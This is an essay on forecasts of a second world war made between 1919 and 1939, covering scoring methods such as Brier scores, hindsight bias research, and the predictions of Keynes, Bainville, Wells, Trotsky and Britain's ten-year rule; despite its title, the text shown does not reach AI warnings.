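# Interwar Forecasts of a Second World War and What They Teach About Judging AI Warnings

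## The years 1919–1939 and how a forecast is scored

The Second World War began in Europe on 1 September 1939, when Germany attacked Poland, less than twenty-one years after the armistice that ended the First World War. In the interval, politicians, generals, novelists, diplomats and investors kept asking whether Europe would fight again, and many of them wrote down an answer or put money on one. Many of these forecasts survive, and they contradict one another. To judge them, we need to know the order of events and have a way to measure how right a forecast was, since hardly any turned out simply true or false.

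### From Versailles to the attack on Poland

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919. Under the treaty, it lost Alsace and Lorraine to France and large eastern districts to the new Polish state. It had to accept responsibility for the war and pay reparations. It could keep an army of no more than 100,000 men, none of them in the Rhineland, the region along its western border. Danzig, a mostly German port on the Baltic, became a free city under the League of Nations, the new international body for settling disputes. A corridor of Polish land separated East Prussia from the rest of Germany.

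At Locarno in 1925, Germany voluntarily accepted its new borders with France and Belgium, and Britain and Italy promised to uphold them. Germany made no such commitment about its borders with Poland and Czechoslovakia. A few fairly calm years followed, until the Depression began with the Wall Street crash of October 1929. Unemployment and a deadlocked parliament helped the Nazi party grow, and in January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed its leader, Adolf Hitler, chancellor.

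Hitler then dismantled the treaty in stages. He brought back conscription in March 1935, sent troops into the Rhineland on 7 March 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. That summer he demanded the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border districts of Czechoslovakia, and at Munich on 30 September Britain and France agreed that he should have them. Munich was the high point of appeasement, the British and French policy of meeting German demands to avoid war. On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague and the remaining Czech lands, where Hitler could no longer claim to be uniting Germans. Britain and France then promised to defend Poland. On 23 August Germany and the Soviet Union, until then openly hostile to each other, signed a non-aggression pact. The German army invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war on 3 September.

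Other wars were already under way. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and went to full-scale war with China in 1937. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and German and Italian forces fought in the Spanish Civil War from 1936. Some respected people expected the next great war to start in the Pacific. In *1939 Revisited*, a lecture on his own earlier work, the historian A. J. P. Taylor (1981) remarked that, judging by its defence papers, Britain worried more about Japan than about Germany.

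### The parts of a forecast

A full forecast of another great war contains at least six predictions, each of which can fail separately: whether there will be a war, when, between whom, from what cause, in what form and at what scale. Suppose a newspaper columnist had written this at the start of January 1934: "Within five years Germany will go to war with Poland over Danzig. France will fight at Poland's side and Britain will stay neutral. Bombers will drop poison gas on the capitals in the first week, and it will all be over in six months."

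| Part | The columnist | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | A war between great powers | Germany fought France and Britain | Right |
| When | By January 1939 | September 1939 | Late by eight months |
| Between whom | Germany against Poland and France, Britain neutral | Britain declared war on the third day; the Soviet Union, Italy, Japan and the United States all fought in the end | Partly right |
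| Cause | Danzig | Danzig was the occasion; historians dispute the cause | Depends on the historian |
| Form | Gas on the capitals in the first week | Bombs fell on Warsaw, but no air force dropped gas on a European capital | Mostly wrong |
| Scale | Six months | Nearly six years and tens of millions of dead | Wrong |

He can look like a prophet or a crank, depending on which line is quoted. His confident detail also made his forecast less likely to be right in full. If he was 70 per cent sure of each of its six parts, assuming the earlier parts came true, the chance of all six coming true was 0.7 to the sixth power, about 12 per cent.

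The row on causes combines two separate ideas. A structural forecast is a prediction that lasting conditions, such as a resented treaty or an arms race, will produce a catastrophe, usually with no date given. The trigger is the particular event that sets the catastrophe off, in this case the attack on Poland. Someone in 1920 could have made a correct structural forecast without foreseeing the trigger. Real forecasts were often right in one respect and wrong in another. Taylor recalled that when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, he was sure Hitler would move into Austria immediately afterwards. Hitler did take Austria, but two years later.

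### Hits, false alarms and probabilities

A warning is a forecast of harm addressed to someone who could act on it. Once it has a deadline, there are four ways for warnings and events to combine:

| | War came by the deadline | No war came by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | Hit | False alarm |
| Nobody warned | Miss | Correct silence |

All four cells matter, because it is easy to look good in one or two of them. If two forecasters had been asked every January from 1920 to 1939 whether a war between great powers would break out in Europe that year, a pessimist who always said yes would have had one hit, nineteen false alarms and no misses. An optimist who always said no would have had nineteen correct silences and one miss, and would have been right 95 per cent of the time. Neither would have distinguished 1939 from any other year. The false-alarm cell is also hard to interpret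 because it includes self-defeating forecasts, which are warnings that look false afterwards because people acted on them.

The Brier score is a finer measure for forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose a diplomat puts the chance of a great European war at 10 per cent for 1936, 20 for 1937, 40 for 1938 and 70 for 1939. His squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16 for the three years of peace and 0.09 for 1939, which average 0.075. A colleague who says 25 per cent every year scores 0.0625 three times and then 0.5625, which average about 0.19. A pessimist who is certain of war every year scores 0.75, while an optimist who is certain of peace scores 0.25, the same as someone who says 50 per cent every year.

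The colleague said one in four and war came in one year out of four, so his calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, is perfect. The diplomat still scores better because his probabilities rose as the war drew near. A forecaster also gets the best expected score by announcing what he believes. If he believes the chance is *p* but announces *q*, his expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* = *p*.

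A forecast can't be scored this way without a date. "There will be another war" can never be proved wrong, because the forecaster can always say the war is still to come. The economist John Maynard Keynes attacked the peace treaty in his book of December 1919 and predicted vengeance, but he named no year. Anyone scoring his forecast has to choose a deadline, and the choice decides whether it counts as a false alarm (after ten years) or a hit (after twenty). Long deadlines also make hits easier to get by luck. If the chance of a great war were 3 per cent in any one year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. Someone who knew only that base rate (how often something happens in a whole class of similar cases) could predict a war within twenty years and be right nearly half the time.

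### Hindsight bias and selection by outcome

Anyone who now reads a warning from 1933 knows how the decade ended. People who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found a way to measure this bias for his doctorate. In the introduction to *Hindsight bias*, a part of his book *Judgment and Decision Making*, he recalled that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the signals that the American command missed before Pearl Harbor had partly prompted the work. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

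In Fischhoff's first experiment, each student read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814 and listed four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group read only that. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which ending had happened, which was false for three of the groups. All the students then divided 100 per cent among the four endings according to how likely the passage made each one seem. Students who had not been told the ending gave a British victory 33.8 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2. Fischhoff ran six versions covering four events, which gave 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students who had been told an ending rated it more likely than those who had not,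 by 10.8 percentage points on average, whether or not it was the true one.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. In much the same way, knowing that war came makes a paragraph in an old speech or dispatch seem prophetic.

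Trying to ignore the ending did little good. In the second experiment Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered; those who knew it overestimated the others' foresight by 8.7 points. In a related study Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth collected predictions on the eve of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972 and later asked the same people what they had predicted. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened. These results suggest that a letter sent in 1936 is a more reliable record of what its writer expected than a memoir published in 1946.

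The size of the effect is less certain than the first paper suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, one successful and two not. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations between those who knew the ending and those who did not. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; pooling all their comparisons gave a gap of only 0.12. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17, where 1 is a perfect link. So the bias is probably real and often modest. It is also hard to reduce. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's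 look back at the field, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might.

Predictions written down beforehand offer stronger protection. In *Predicting the Past* (2025), Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, urge historians to state what they expect closed archives to contain and how confident they are, then check when the files open. They call such predictions retrodictions, and one of their cases concerns the debts that Britain ran up to the United States in the First World War. A historian had concluded that the new friendship between Churchill and Roosevelt ended the dispute in 1940. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic have since shown that it troubled relations for decades more, and Britain has still not paid. Gill and colleagues also propose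 picking predictions out of published work and testing them later, which is close to what anyone scoring the forecasts of the 1930s does today. They acknowledge that the wording of these predictions is often loose enough for the author to defend whatever happens, that the author's confidence is usually missing, and that a handful of cases cannot support a general rule.

Selection by outcome means studying only the warnings that came before disasters, which leaves out false alarms. Suppose ten of a hundred international crises end in war, and a nervous editor warns of war before eight of those ten and before 45 of the other ninety. A historian who studies only the wars will find that the editor predicted eight out of ten. Across all hundred crises, though, war followed only 8 of the editor's 53 warnings, or about 15 per cent (Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation). Ignoring false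 alarms is especially tempting with interwar forecasts. Someone who predicted war for the spring of 1936, or for the week of Munich, raised a false alarm by any deadline set at the time, but looks right to a reader who remembers only that war came.

### Was the war foreseeable at all?

No scoring rule can show how likely the war was in, say, 1933. Fischhoff made this point about the chance of a nuclear war in the 1960s. A person could put it at 7 per cent or 98.6 per cent and nobody could prove him wrong, because the fact that no such war happened rules out only 100 per cent. A European war did follow the forecasts of the 1930s, so the only estimate ruled out there is zero. Historians have still argued about how likely that war was, and their answers depend largely on what they think Hitler intended.

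In *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), Taylor argued that Hitler wanted what most German politicians wanted, which was to undo the defeat of 1918 and make Germany the strongest power in Europe. In Taylor's account, Hitler had no timetable and took the openings that others gave him. Taylor notoriously called the war itself "a mistake, the result on both sides of diplomatic blunders". In a foreword of 1963 he cited the arms figures as evidence that Hitler had not prepared for a great war. Germany began the war with 1,450 modern fighters and 800 bombers against 950 fighters and 1,300 bombers for Britain and France, and it had fewer tanks. Taylor also counted only seven pages on winning "living space" in the east among the seven hundred of *Mein Kampf*, Hitler's book of the 1920s, and could find no staff, survey or study to carry out the plan. Taylor had himself opposed the Munich agreement,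 speaking against it at public meetings in 1938 while the audience shouted that he wanted war.

Hugh Trevor-Roper, then Regius Professor of History at Oxford, replied with a furious review, which Robertson (1971) reprinted in *The Origins of the Second World War*, a collection with the same title as Taylor's book. He argued that Hitler had announced a war of conquest against Russia in *Mein Kampf*, kept to that aim for twenty years and then carried it out. Trevor-Roper cited the record of a November 1937 meeting at which Hitler told his commanders that Germany must face the risk of a European war by 1943–45 at the latest. He also cited a record from May 1939, in which Hitler said that the dispute was not about Danzig and that the aim was living space in the east. Taylor answered that the first document was a copy of a copy of notes that an officer, Colonel Hossbach, had written from memory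 five days after the meeting. That objection is fair, but it does not apply to *Mein Kampf* or the speech of May 1939.

Later opinion of Taylor's book has mostly been mixed. Times Higher Education called it massively influential but noted that few historians fully accepted its thesis. Ferguson (2006), in *The Pity of Peace*, judged Taylor right about the muddle of the Western governments but profoundly wrong to liken Hitler's foreign policy to that of his predecessors. Taylor partly conceded in 1981, saying he should have written that Hitler did have a blueprint, supplied by history. It was the peace settlement of 1919, whose conditions he would overturn one after another.

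Trevor-Roper argued that a careful reader of *Mein Kampf* could have forecast the war from publicly available evidence, and he named one who did, the historian Sir Robert Ensor. Ensor is a good example, but Trevor-Roper chose him in 1961 from among those whom events had proved right. Arnold Toynbee, one of Britain's most learned observers, talked with Hitler in 1936 and assured the prime minister in a confidential memorandum that Hitler's aims were limited.

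On some parts of the forecast, Taylor and Trevor-Roper were closer than their tone suggests. Taylor too thought it "perfectly obvious" that Germany would try to become a great power again, so neither man regarded German expansion as a surprise. They disagreed about how far it was bound to go, and so about whether it had to lead to a great war. Trevor-Roper's own documents undercut any claim to have foreseen the date and the list of enemies as well. In May 1939 Hitler had decided to attack Poland at the first opportunity but still hoped to avoid fighting Britain and France at the same time, so less than four months before he gave the order, he could not have said for certain which countries he would be at war with by the autumn.

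## Predictions in books, essays and speeches

Some writers forecast another great war before the first one had ended. In September 1918 the American magazine *Everybody's* printed "The War of 1938" by Eugene P. Lyle, subtitled "A Terrible Warning Against a Premature Peace". In Lyle's story the tired Allies accept a German peace offer in 1918 instead of fighting on to decisive victory. Germany disarms and pays reparations, but it immediately starts planning revenge, and its merchant ships bring home materials so that it can do without imports. In 1938, when a twenty-year moratorium on its debts runs out, Germany overruns Europe and storms England from the air. The story ends with the United States and Britain's overseas dominions waiting for a last attack in Egypt and India.

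Readers called Lyle an "irresponsible alarmist", according to Futility Closet's *The Next War*, a short modern account of the story. He correctly predicted that Germany would rearm, try to make itself independent of imports and overrun most of Europe, though the conquest came a year or two later than he said. He was wrong about England, which held out. Some of the resemblance between the story and the real war also comes from the modern account, which calls the German attack a blitzkrieg, a word that few English readers knew before 1939.

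### Keynes and Bainville on the treaty

Keynes advised the British delegation in Paris until June 1919, when he resigned over the terms. His famous prediction in *The economic consequences of the peace* was conditional: if the Allies deliberately set out to impoverish central Europe, "vengeance, I dare predict, will not limp". The vengeance he described does not look much like the war that began in 1939. He expected a "final civil war" between reaction and revolution, worse than the war just over, which would destroy the civilisation of his generation whichever side won.

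Keynes expected poverty to cause another war. He complained that the treaty did nothing to make Germany and Austria into good neighbours, steady the new states of the east or bring Russia back into Europe. But he was less sure of his forecast than his later admirers have been. He began his chapter on remedies by admitting that the signs did not all point one way and that people may expect consequences too soon. He thought that "hidden currents" would shape the coming year and that nobody could predict the outcome.

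In *How Economist John Maynard Keynes Essentially Predicted World War II*, Ronchini (2024) counts Hitler's moves after 1933 as the vengeance Keynes had predicted. I would describe the connection more loosely.

Keynes did not name a country that would attack another. His forecast was conditional, and it is unclear whether the condition was met, because the Allies cut Germany's payments in 1924 and arranged a large loan. If it was not met, the forecast was neither a hit nor a false alarm.

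The French royalist historian Jacques Bainville (1920), in *Les conséquences politiques de la paix*, thought Keynes was wrong to focus on economics. Typhus, shortages and worthless money had not stopped Poland and Soviet Russia from fighting each other, so he expected the balance of strength between states, not poverty, to decide whether Germany fought. Bainville called the treaty *une paix trop douce pour ce qu'elle a de dur*, a peace too gentle for what was harsh in it. It took land from Germany in the east, limited its army and imposed a debt that might take thirty or fifty years to pay, but it left sixty million Germans in a single state, beside forty million French people and a string of weak new countries. Germans therefore had a reason to break the treaty and the means to do it. He thought disarming them would not help for long, because Napoleon had disarmed Prussia after beating it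 in 1806 but left the Prussian state in place, and it had rebuilt its army in five years.

Bainville then went round the map:

| Country | What Bainville expected in 1920 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Too weak and too German to stay out of Germany for long | Germany annexed it in March 1938 |
| Czechoslovakia | With three million Germans inside it and Germany around it, it would stay neutral out of caution and end in subjection | It allied itself with France in 1924, lost the Sudetenland in 1938 and Prague in 1939 |
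| Poland | Germany would close the corridor to East Prussia once nobody could stop it | Germany invaded in September 1939 |
| Russia | It would join Germany to divide Poland | It did so in 1939, and Germany attacked it in 1941 |
| Italy | Cheated of its gains on the Adriatic, it would drift back towards Germany | It became Germany's formal ally in May 1939 |
| Hungary | The likeliest country to unite the Danube region, perhaps on Germany's behalf | It regained some land as Germany's partner but united nobody |
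| Belgium | The one solid ally France had | It returned to neutrality in 1936 |

He compared the Polish case to a victor giving Spain a strip of France reaching to Bordeaux and leaving the French a cut-off piece around Bayonne. France would accept this only as long as the victor forced it to and Spain could defend the strip. His Russian forecast was bolder, because Germany and Bolshevik Russia seemed unlikely allies. He reasoned that both would want to destroy Poland because both had lost land to it, and he expected them to partition it as Prussia, Austria and Russia had done in the eighteenth century. He also reprinted an anonymous article of July 1920, probably by a Polish historian, which said that Germany planned to recover its old eastern borders first, then dominate eastern Europe, and take revenge in the west last. Hitler attacked Poland in 1939 and France in 1940, but left most of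 the conquest of the east until afterwards.

Bainville missed some large things. He thought that common interest would always bring Germany and Russia together again, so he did not foresee the German invasion of 1941. He wrote that the Germans might soon have "un seul chef", a single leader, but nothing in the book resembles Hitler's programme of racial conquest. He also refused on principle to date his predictions, quoting the Italian statesman di Rudinì's advice never to give dates.

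### The line attributed to Foch

Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander in 1918, supposedly said of the Treaty of Versailles, "This is not peace. It is an armistice for twenty years." If he did, his forecast was the most accurate on timing. Germany attacked Poland 20 years and 65 days after the treaty was signed on 28 June 1919.

The evidence that Foch said it is poor. In a history blog post, *Foch and the Twenty Year Armistice*, Beach Combing (2016) tried to trace the line with readers' help. The *Oxford Dictionary of Quotations* takes it from the memoirs of Paul Reynaud, a former French prime minister, published in French in 1960. A reader found it in the first volume of Churchill's history of the war, published in 1948, where Churchill praises its "singular accuracy" but gives no source.

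The oldest version found appeared in the *Leeds Mercury* on 18 October 1939, almost seven weeks into the new war. A news agency correspondent had heard the story at lunch from an officer, who had heard it from one of Foch's aides. The words and the occasion both differ. In this version, Foch is waiting in November 1918 to learn whether the Germans will accept the armistice, and when they do he says, "The war is postponed for twenty years."

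Another reader of the blog checked a book of Foch's conversations that his aide Charles Bugnet published in 1929, and the line is not there. Bugnet does show that Foch believed France had squandered its victory. Foch had wanted a treaty that kept France on the Rhine for good, and on the day of the signing he was at Kreuznach in the occupied Rhineland. So he quite likely expected another war and said so. The figure of twenty years is much more doubtful, since nobody in this search found it in print before September 1939, when the war had begun and the interval was known.

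### Wells and Trotsky

H. G. Wells's novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), written as a history book from the year 2106, has the next war start at Danzig in January 1940. A Polish traveller of Jewish origin, sitting in a train at the station, struggles with a badly fitting dental plate. A young Nazi on the platform takes the man's grimaces for an insult to his uniform and shoots him. The real war began four months earlier than Wells predicted, also at Danzig and between Germany and Poland.

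Almost everything the novel predicts after the first shot is wrong. Poland and Germany are evenly matched and fight to a standstill over about ten years. Britain stays neutral, France and the Soviet Union hardly take part, and Czechoslovakia escapes occupation. Aircraft drop gas on Berlin. An epidemic then kills half of humanity, and the people who run the world's air transport set up a world government. Danzig was also easy to predict by 1933. Bainville had pointed to it thirteen years earlier, as had anyone who thought the corridor could not last.

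Wells had been making predictions for decades, and some had proved right. Zenko's *Predicting Future War* lists the best and worst from Wells's *Anticipations* of 1901, including the forecast that somebody would fly an aeroplane "very probably before 1950" and that armies would use it at once. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. The military prediction was a good one, but the deadline for flight was so late that it would have been hard to miss. In newspaper columns of 1923 and 1924, Wells also predicted a war between the United States and Japan.

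On 18 March 1939, three days after German troops entered Prague, Sybil Vincent of the London *Daily Herald* asked Leon Trotsky, the exiled Russian revolutionary, whether a world war was inevitable. He answered that it was, unless revolution came first (*Forecasts by Leon Trotsky*, 1942). He said that capitalism was in an incurable crisis, and that Germany and Italy had grown too strong economically to accept the existing division of colonies. He predicted that war would lead with "absolute inevitability" to world revolution and the end of capitalism.

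He correctly predicted a war that many people expected, but he was wrong about its consequences. He also expected German workers to recover from their defeat before long. In February 1940 he told another interviewer that none of the governments then in power would survive the war, but Stalin's did.

### How the forecasts score

All five writers expected a great war, so the table covers the other parts of their forecasts. It omits Foch because nobody can verify what he said.

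| Forecast | When | Between whom | Cause | Form and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyle, 1918 | 1938: a year early | Germany against the rest of Europe, then America: mostly right | A peace made too soon: disputed | Fast conquest and air attack: partly right. England falls: wrong |
| Keynes, 1919 | No date | Reaction against revolution: mostly wrong | Impoverishing central Europe: disputed | Worse than 1914–18: right. A civil war that ends civilisation: wrong |
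| Bainville, 1920 | No date | Germany and Russia against Poland: right until 1941 | A strong, resentful Germany beside weak neighbours: disputed | The whole continent tips over: right, but vague |
| Wells, 1933 | January 1940: four months late | Germany against Poland: right. Britain neutral: wrong | A shooting at Danzig: right place, wrong incident | Gas, ten years of deadlock, then plague: mostly wrong |
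| Trotsky, March 1939 | No date | Rival capitalist powers: partly right | A struggle over colonies and markets: disputed | World revolution: wrong |

Bainville made the best of these forecasts, mainly because he named the countries and explained why each would act as it did. The two writers who named a year both came within about a year of the outbreak, but they were writing fiction and needed a date for the story whether or not they believed in it. Nobody gave a probability, so none of these forecasts can be given a Brier score.

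### One war, opposite theories

The word "disputed" appears in four of the five rows because men who recommended conflicting policies could each have said in September 1939 that events had proved them right. Keynes wanted the Allies to ask less of Germany and help it recover. Bainville wanted them to break Germany into separate states, so that it could not act on its grievances. Lyle wanted them to go on fighting in 1918. General John Pershing, who commanded the American army in France, agreed with Lyle and warned in October 1918 that the Allies risked another war unless they dictated peace in Berlin.

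A correct prediction supports a theory only against rivals that made the event less likely. Suppose a reader in 1920 gives a one in three chance each to Keynes's view that the treaty was too harsh, Bainville's view that it was too weak for its harshness, and the British government's view that it was sound. A great war within twenty years is 80 per cent likely under each of the first two views and 20 per cent likely under the third. When the war comes, Bayes' rule multiplies the chance of each view by the probability of war under that view, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Keynes and Bainville each rise to 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent, and the official view falls to about 11 per cent. The war is strong evidence against the official view, but it doesn't help the reader choose between Keynes and Bainville.

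Bainville's and Keynes's more specific predictions can help decide between their views. If Bainville's view implied a 30 per cent chance that Germany and Russia would divide Poland, and Keynes's implied 10 per cent, then the pact of August 1939 triples the odds of Bainville's view relative to Keynes's. These figures are invented, and the real comparison is less clear, because a follower of Keynes could accept everything Bainville said about Poland and Russia and still hold that reparations and poverty had brought Hitler to power.

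A better test is what happened when the Allies eased the treaty's terms. They reduced reparations in 1924, withdrew their last troops from the Rhineland in 1930, five years early, and in effect gave up reparations in 1932. Hitler came to power the next year and went on dismantling what was left of the treaty. Bainville had predicted that a Germany freed from its debt would use its resources to get rid of the other clauses. In *The Carthaginian Peace*, a reply to Keynes, the French economist Étienne Mantoux argued that Germany could have paid if it had wanted peace more than a second attempt. Keynes's defenders answer that the concessions came too late, after the inflation of 1923 and in the middle of the Depression. Ronchini says roughly the same about the later softening of the treaty.

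Historians still disagree about the peace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay *The Gathering Storm* (not Churchill's book of the same name) rejects the idea that its terms were too harsh. It argues that British and French voters would never have accepted an easy peace, and that the Germans really resented the defeat itself. Georges-Henri Soutou (2018) is closer to Bainville. He describes a contradictory peace that the winners imposed unilaterally and the Germans never inwardly accepted. Churchill approved of Keynes's reservations, according to the International Churchill Society (2016), but he also admired the line he attributed to Foch, who thought the terms too soft.

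The peace after 1945 is ambiguous in the same way. The Allies occupied all of Germany and divided it, as Bainville and Lyle might have wished, and the Americans also paid for western Europe's recovery, as Keynes might have wished. Germany has not attacked its neighbours since, and supporters of either approach can credit it for the peace.

### Forecasts that failed

Some forecasts were optimistic. On 3 July 1919 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, asked the House of Commons to approve the treaty and challenged anyone to find an injustice in its main terms. He hoped Germany would come to see its defeat as its salvation, because the defeat had rid it of the Kaiser and the militarists. Two days later *The Economist* wrote that Germans were not naturally warlike and had just learned that war was not worthwhile. Bainville quoted both with scorn within about a year.

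The optimism grew in the 1920s. In December 1924 Churchill, who later became famous for warning about German air power, wrote to the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, that he did not believe there was "the slightest chance" of a war with Japan in their lifetime. Japan attacked British Malaya in December 1941. When Germany joined the League of Nations in September 1926, the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, told the delegates that the long series of wars between France and Germany was over. Lord Robert Cecil told the League in September 1931 that war had scarcely ever seemed less likely, about a week before Japanese troops began to seize Manchuria.

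People who had met the dictators or watched their armies also made wrong predictions. The American journalist Dorothy Thompson interviewed Hitler in 1931 and wrote of his "startling insignificance". In an item headed "Augur", Time's *Foreign News* recalled her prediction that he would never rule Germany. He became chancellor about fourteen months after the interview. Thompson quickly changed her mind, and the German government expelled her in 1934. She spent the rest of the decade warning Americans about him, so a reader who knew only her later columns would think she had recognized the danger from the start.

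The same item collected mistakes by four other well-informed writers:

| Writer | Forecast or judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Matthews | The Italian defeat at Guadalajara in 1937 was one of history's decisive battles | Franco, whom the Italians were helping, won the Spanish war two years later |
| Basil Liddell Hart | Ethiopia's mobile tactics would probably swamp the Italian invaders | Italy took Addis Ababa in May 1936 |
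| Edgar Ansel Mowrer | Two years of war in China would break Japanese morale | Japan fought on until 1945 |
| G. E. R. Gedye | The Czechoslovak army would fight before it would yield | The government gave way after Munich |

These men were capable observers, and Mowrer and Gedye had both reported from countries that the Nazis took over. They were proved wrong because they made predictions that could be checked within a year or two. Keynes and Bainville ran less risk because neither gave a date, so it would be unfair to conclude that the treaty's critics in 1920 had better judgement than the correspondents of 1937.

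*Time*'s list also goes back to 1864, when the London *Times* wrote that General Sherman had gained nothing by capturing Atlanta except longer supply lines. An editor searching seventy years of newspapers can easily fill a column with either errors or correct predictions. Neither the list nor the famous warnings can therefore show how often such predictions were right.

### What a collection of quotations can show

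Lloyd George belongs in both kinds of collection. In March 1919 he warned the peace conference in a memorandum that he could imagine no greater cause of future war than surrounding Germany with small states full of Germans who wanted to rejoin it. A few months later he defended the treaty in Parliament. A fair record of his foresight would need the memorandum, the speech and anything else he said on the subject over the next twenty years.

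Publishers also help successful forecasts survive. The Trotskyist journal *Fourth International* printed Trotsky's 1939 interview as "Forecasts" in March 1942, when half of it had come true. A 1995 reissue of Bainville came with a summary placing him among the few historians who had foreseen how history would unfold. Books that predicted a Franco-British war or a century of calm have not had this help. Historians therefore start with a set of books already skewed toward forecasts that came true.

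Luck can also explain an accurate date. Suppose that in 1933 ten novelists each pick a random year from the next twenty for the start of the next great war. Each has a 15 per cent chance of picking 1938, 1939 or 1940, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. People will remember the novel that came close. Wells may have had better reasons than a random guesser, but his date alone does not prove that he did.

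Quotations are still good evidence of what it was possible to think. Bainville's book shows that in 1920 someone who studied the map carefully could see why Germany and Russia might divide Poland, so the idea was not out of reach in 1939. But we can't learn from the book how many equally careful people reached some other conclusion. To find that out, a researcher would have to choose the sample before looking at the results, for example by taking every article on foreign affairs in three newspapers from 1920 to 1938, recording each forecast with its deadline, and scoring them all. Failed forecasts would then be as likely to be counted as successful ones.

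## Diplomatic reports, defence planning and intelligence estimates

Government files come closer to a fair sample of forecasts than books do, because clerks kept the predictions that failed along with those that came true. The files also show who received a warning and, sometimes, what that person did next.

### The Fontainebleau Memorandum

Lloyd George drew up his memorandum of 25 March 1919 after a weekend at Fontainebleau, outside Paris, where he and a few advisers had worked out how far Britain would go to meet French demands. Besides his remark about small states full of Germans, it contains a rough date. He wrote that exhausted nations could easily patch up a peace that would last thirty years, but that it would be hard to draft one that would still hold when the people who remembered the war were dead. He also thought that a peace conference commission's proposal to put 2.1 million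 Germans under Polish rule must lead sooner or later to a new war in eastern Europe.

The war did begin in Poland, but ten years sooner than Lloyd George had allowed for. He had expected the memory of the trenches to keep the peace for a generation, but Hitler, who broke it, had served in them. Lloyd George's greatest worry in 1919 was that Germany would turn Bolshevik and put its talent for organisation at Lenin's disposal, which never happened.

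Lloyd George also used the memorandum to negotiate. He opposed a long French occupation of the Rhineland, and a warning about German resentment helped his case. Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister, replied that if the Allies wanted to appease Germany, they could offer it colonies, ships and trade instead of other people's land in the east. The conference did soften the Polish terms and did not give Danzig to Poland.

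### The Ten Year Rule

On 15 August 1919, less than five months after the memorandum, Lloyd George's War Cabinet told the army, navy and air force to draft their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. Officials soon called this the ten-year rule. According to *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence, ministers at first wanted it only as a basis for revising the budgets after the war's sudden end. Defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million two years later. Most of this fall would have happened anyway because three million soldiers were going home, and the historian John Ferris has shown that the rule had little effect on the services' plans before about 1924.

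The war minister openly confirmed the instruction in 1922, in answer to a question recorded in Hansard, the official report of debates in Parliament. In 1924 the prime minister added that the services were still to provide for expanding their trained units in an emergency (Hansard, 1924).

In July 1928 Churchill, who was then Chancellor of the Exchequer and wanted to hold down spending, persuaded his colleagues to keep the rule in force until they cancelled it. The Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928) set out the new assumption that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years", so the ten-year period restarted each day. As safeguards, the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs discussed strategy, had to review the assumption every year by June, and any department or dominion government could ask for an earlier review. Arthur Balfour,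 a former prime minister, objected that nobody could rule out war for ten years from any one moment, and that Britain might find itself nine and a half years short of being ready.

A budgeting assumption is not quite a forecast, because people can budget as if something won't happen without believing that it can't. But the yearly review required ministers to ask whether they thought the assumption still held, so it is fair to score it. The table uses the rule as it stood on 15 August each year and treats it as renewed every year from the start, which is a simplification for the period before 1928.

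| Year of the assumption | It ran until August | Verdict | What came soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 to 1928 | 1929 to 1938 | Right each time | Several calm years after 1924 |
| 1929 | 1939 | Right, by nineteen days | The Wall Street crash in October |
| 1930 | 1940 | Wrong | Nazi gains in the German election of September |
| 1931 | 1941 | Wrong | The Japanese attack in Manchuria in September |

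The rule's eleven correct forecasts out of thirteen are weak evidence of skill, because the ten-year periods overlap and all thirteen results depend on one event, the outbreak of war in September 1939. The permanent version of 1928 did much worse. It was right for its first fourteen months and wrong on every day from 3 September 1929 until the Cabinet dropped it two and a half years later. If we read the rule as a forecast of zero probability, its Brier score over the thirteen Augusts is 2/13, or 0.15. Someone who knew nothing about Germany or Japan could have scored 0.14, slightly better, by saying 25 per cent every August.

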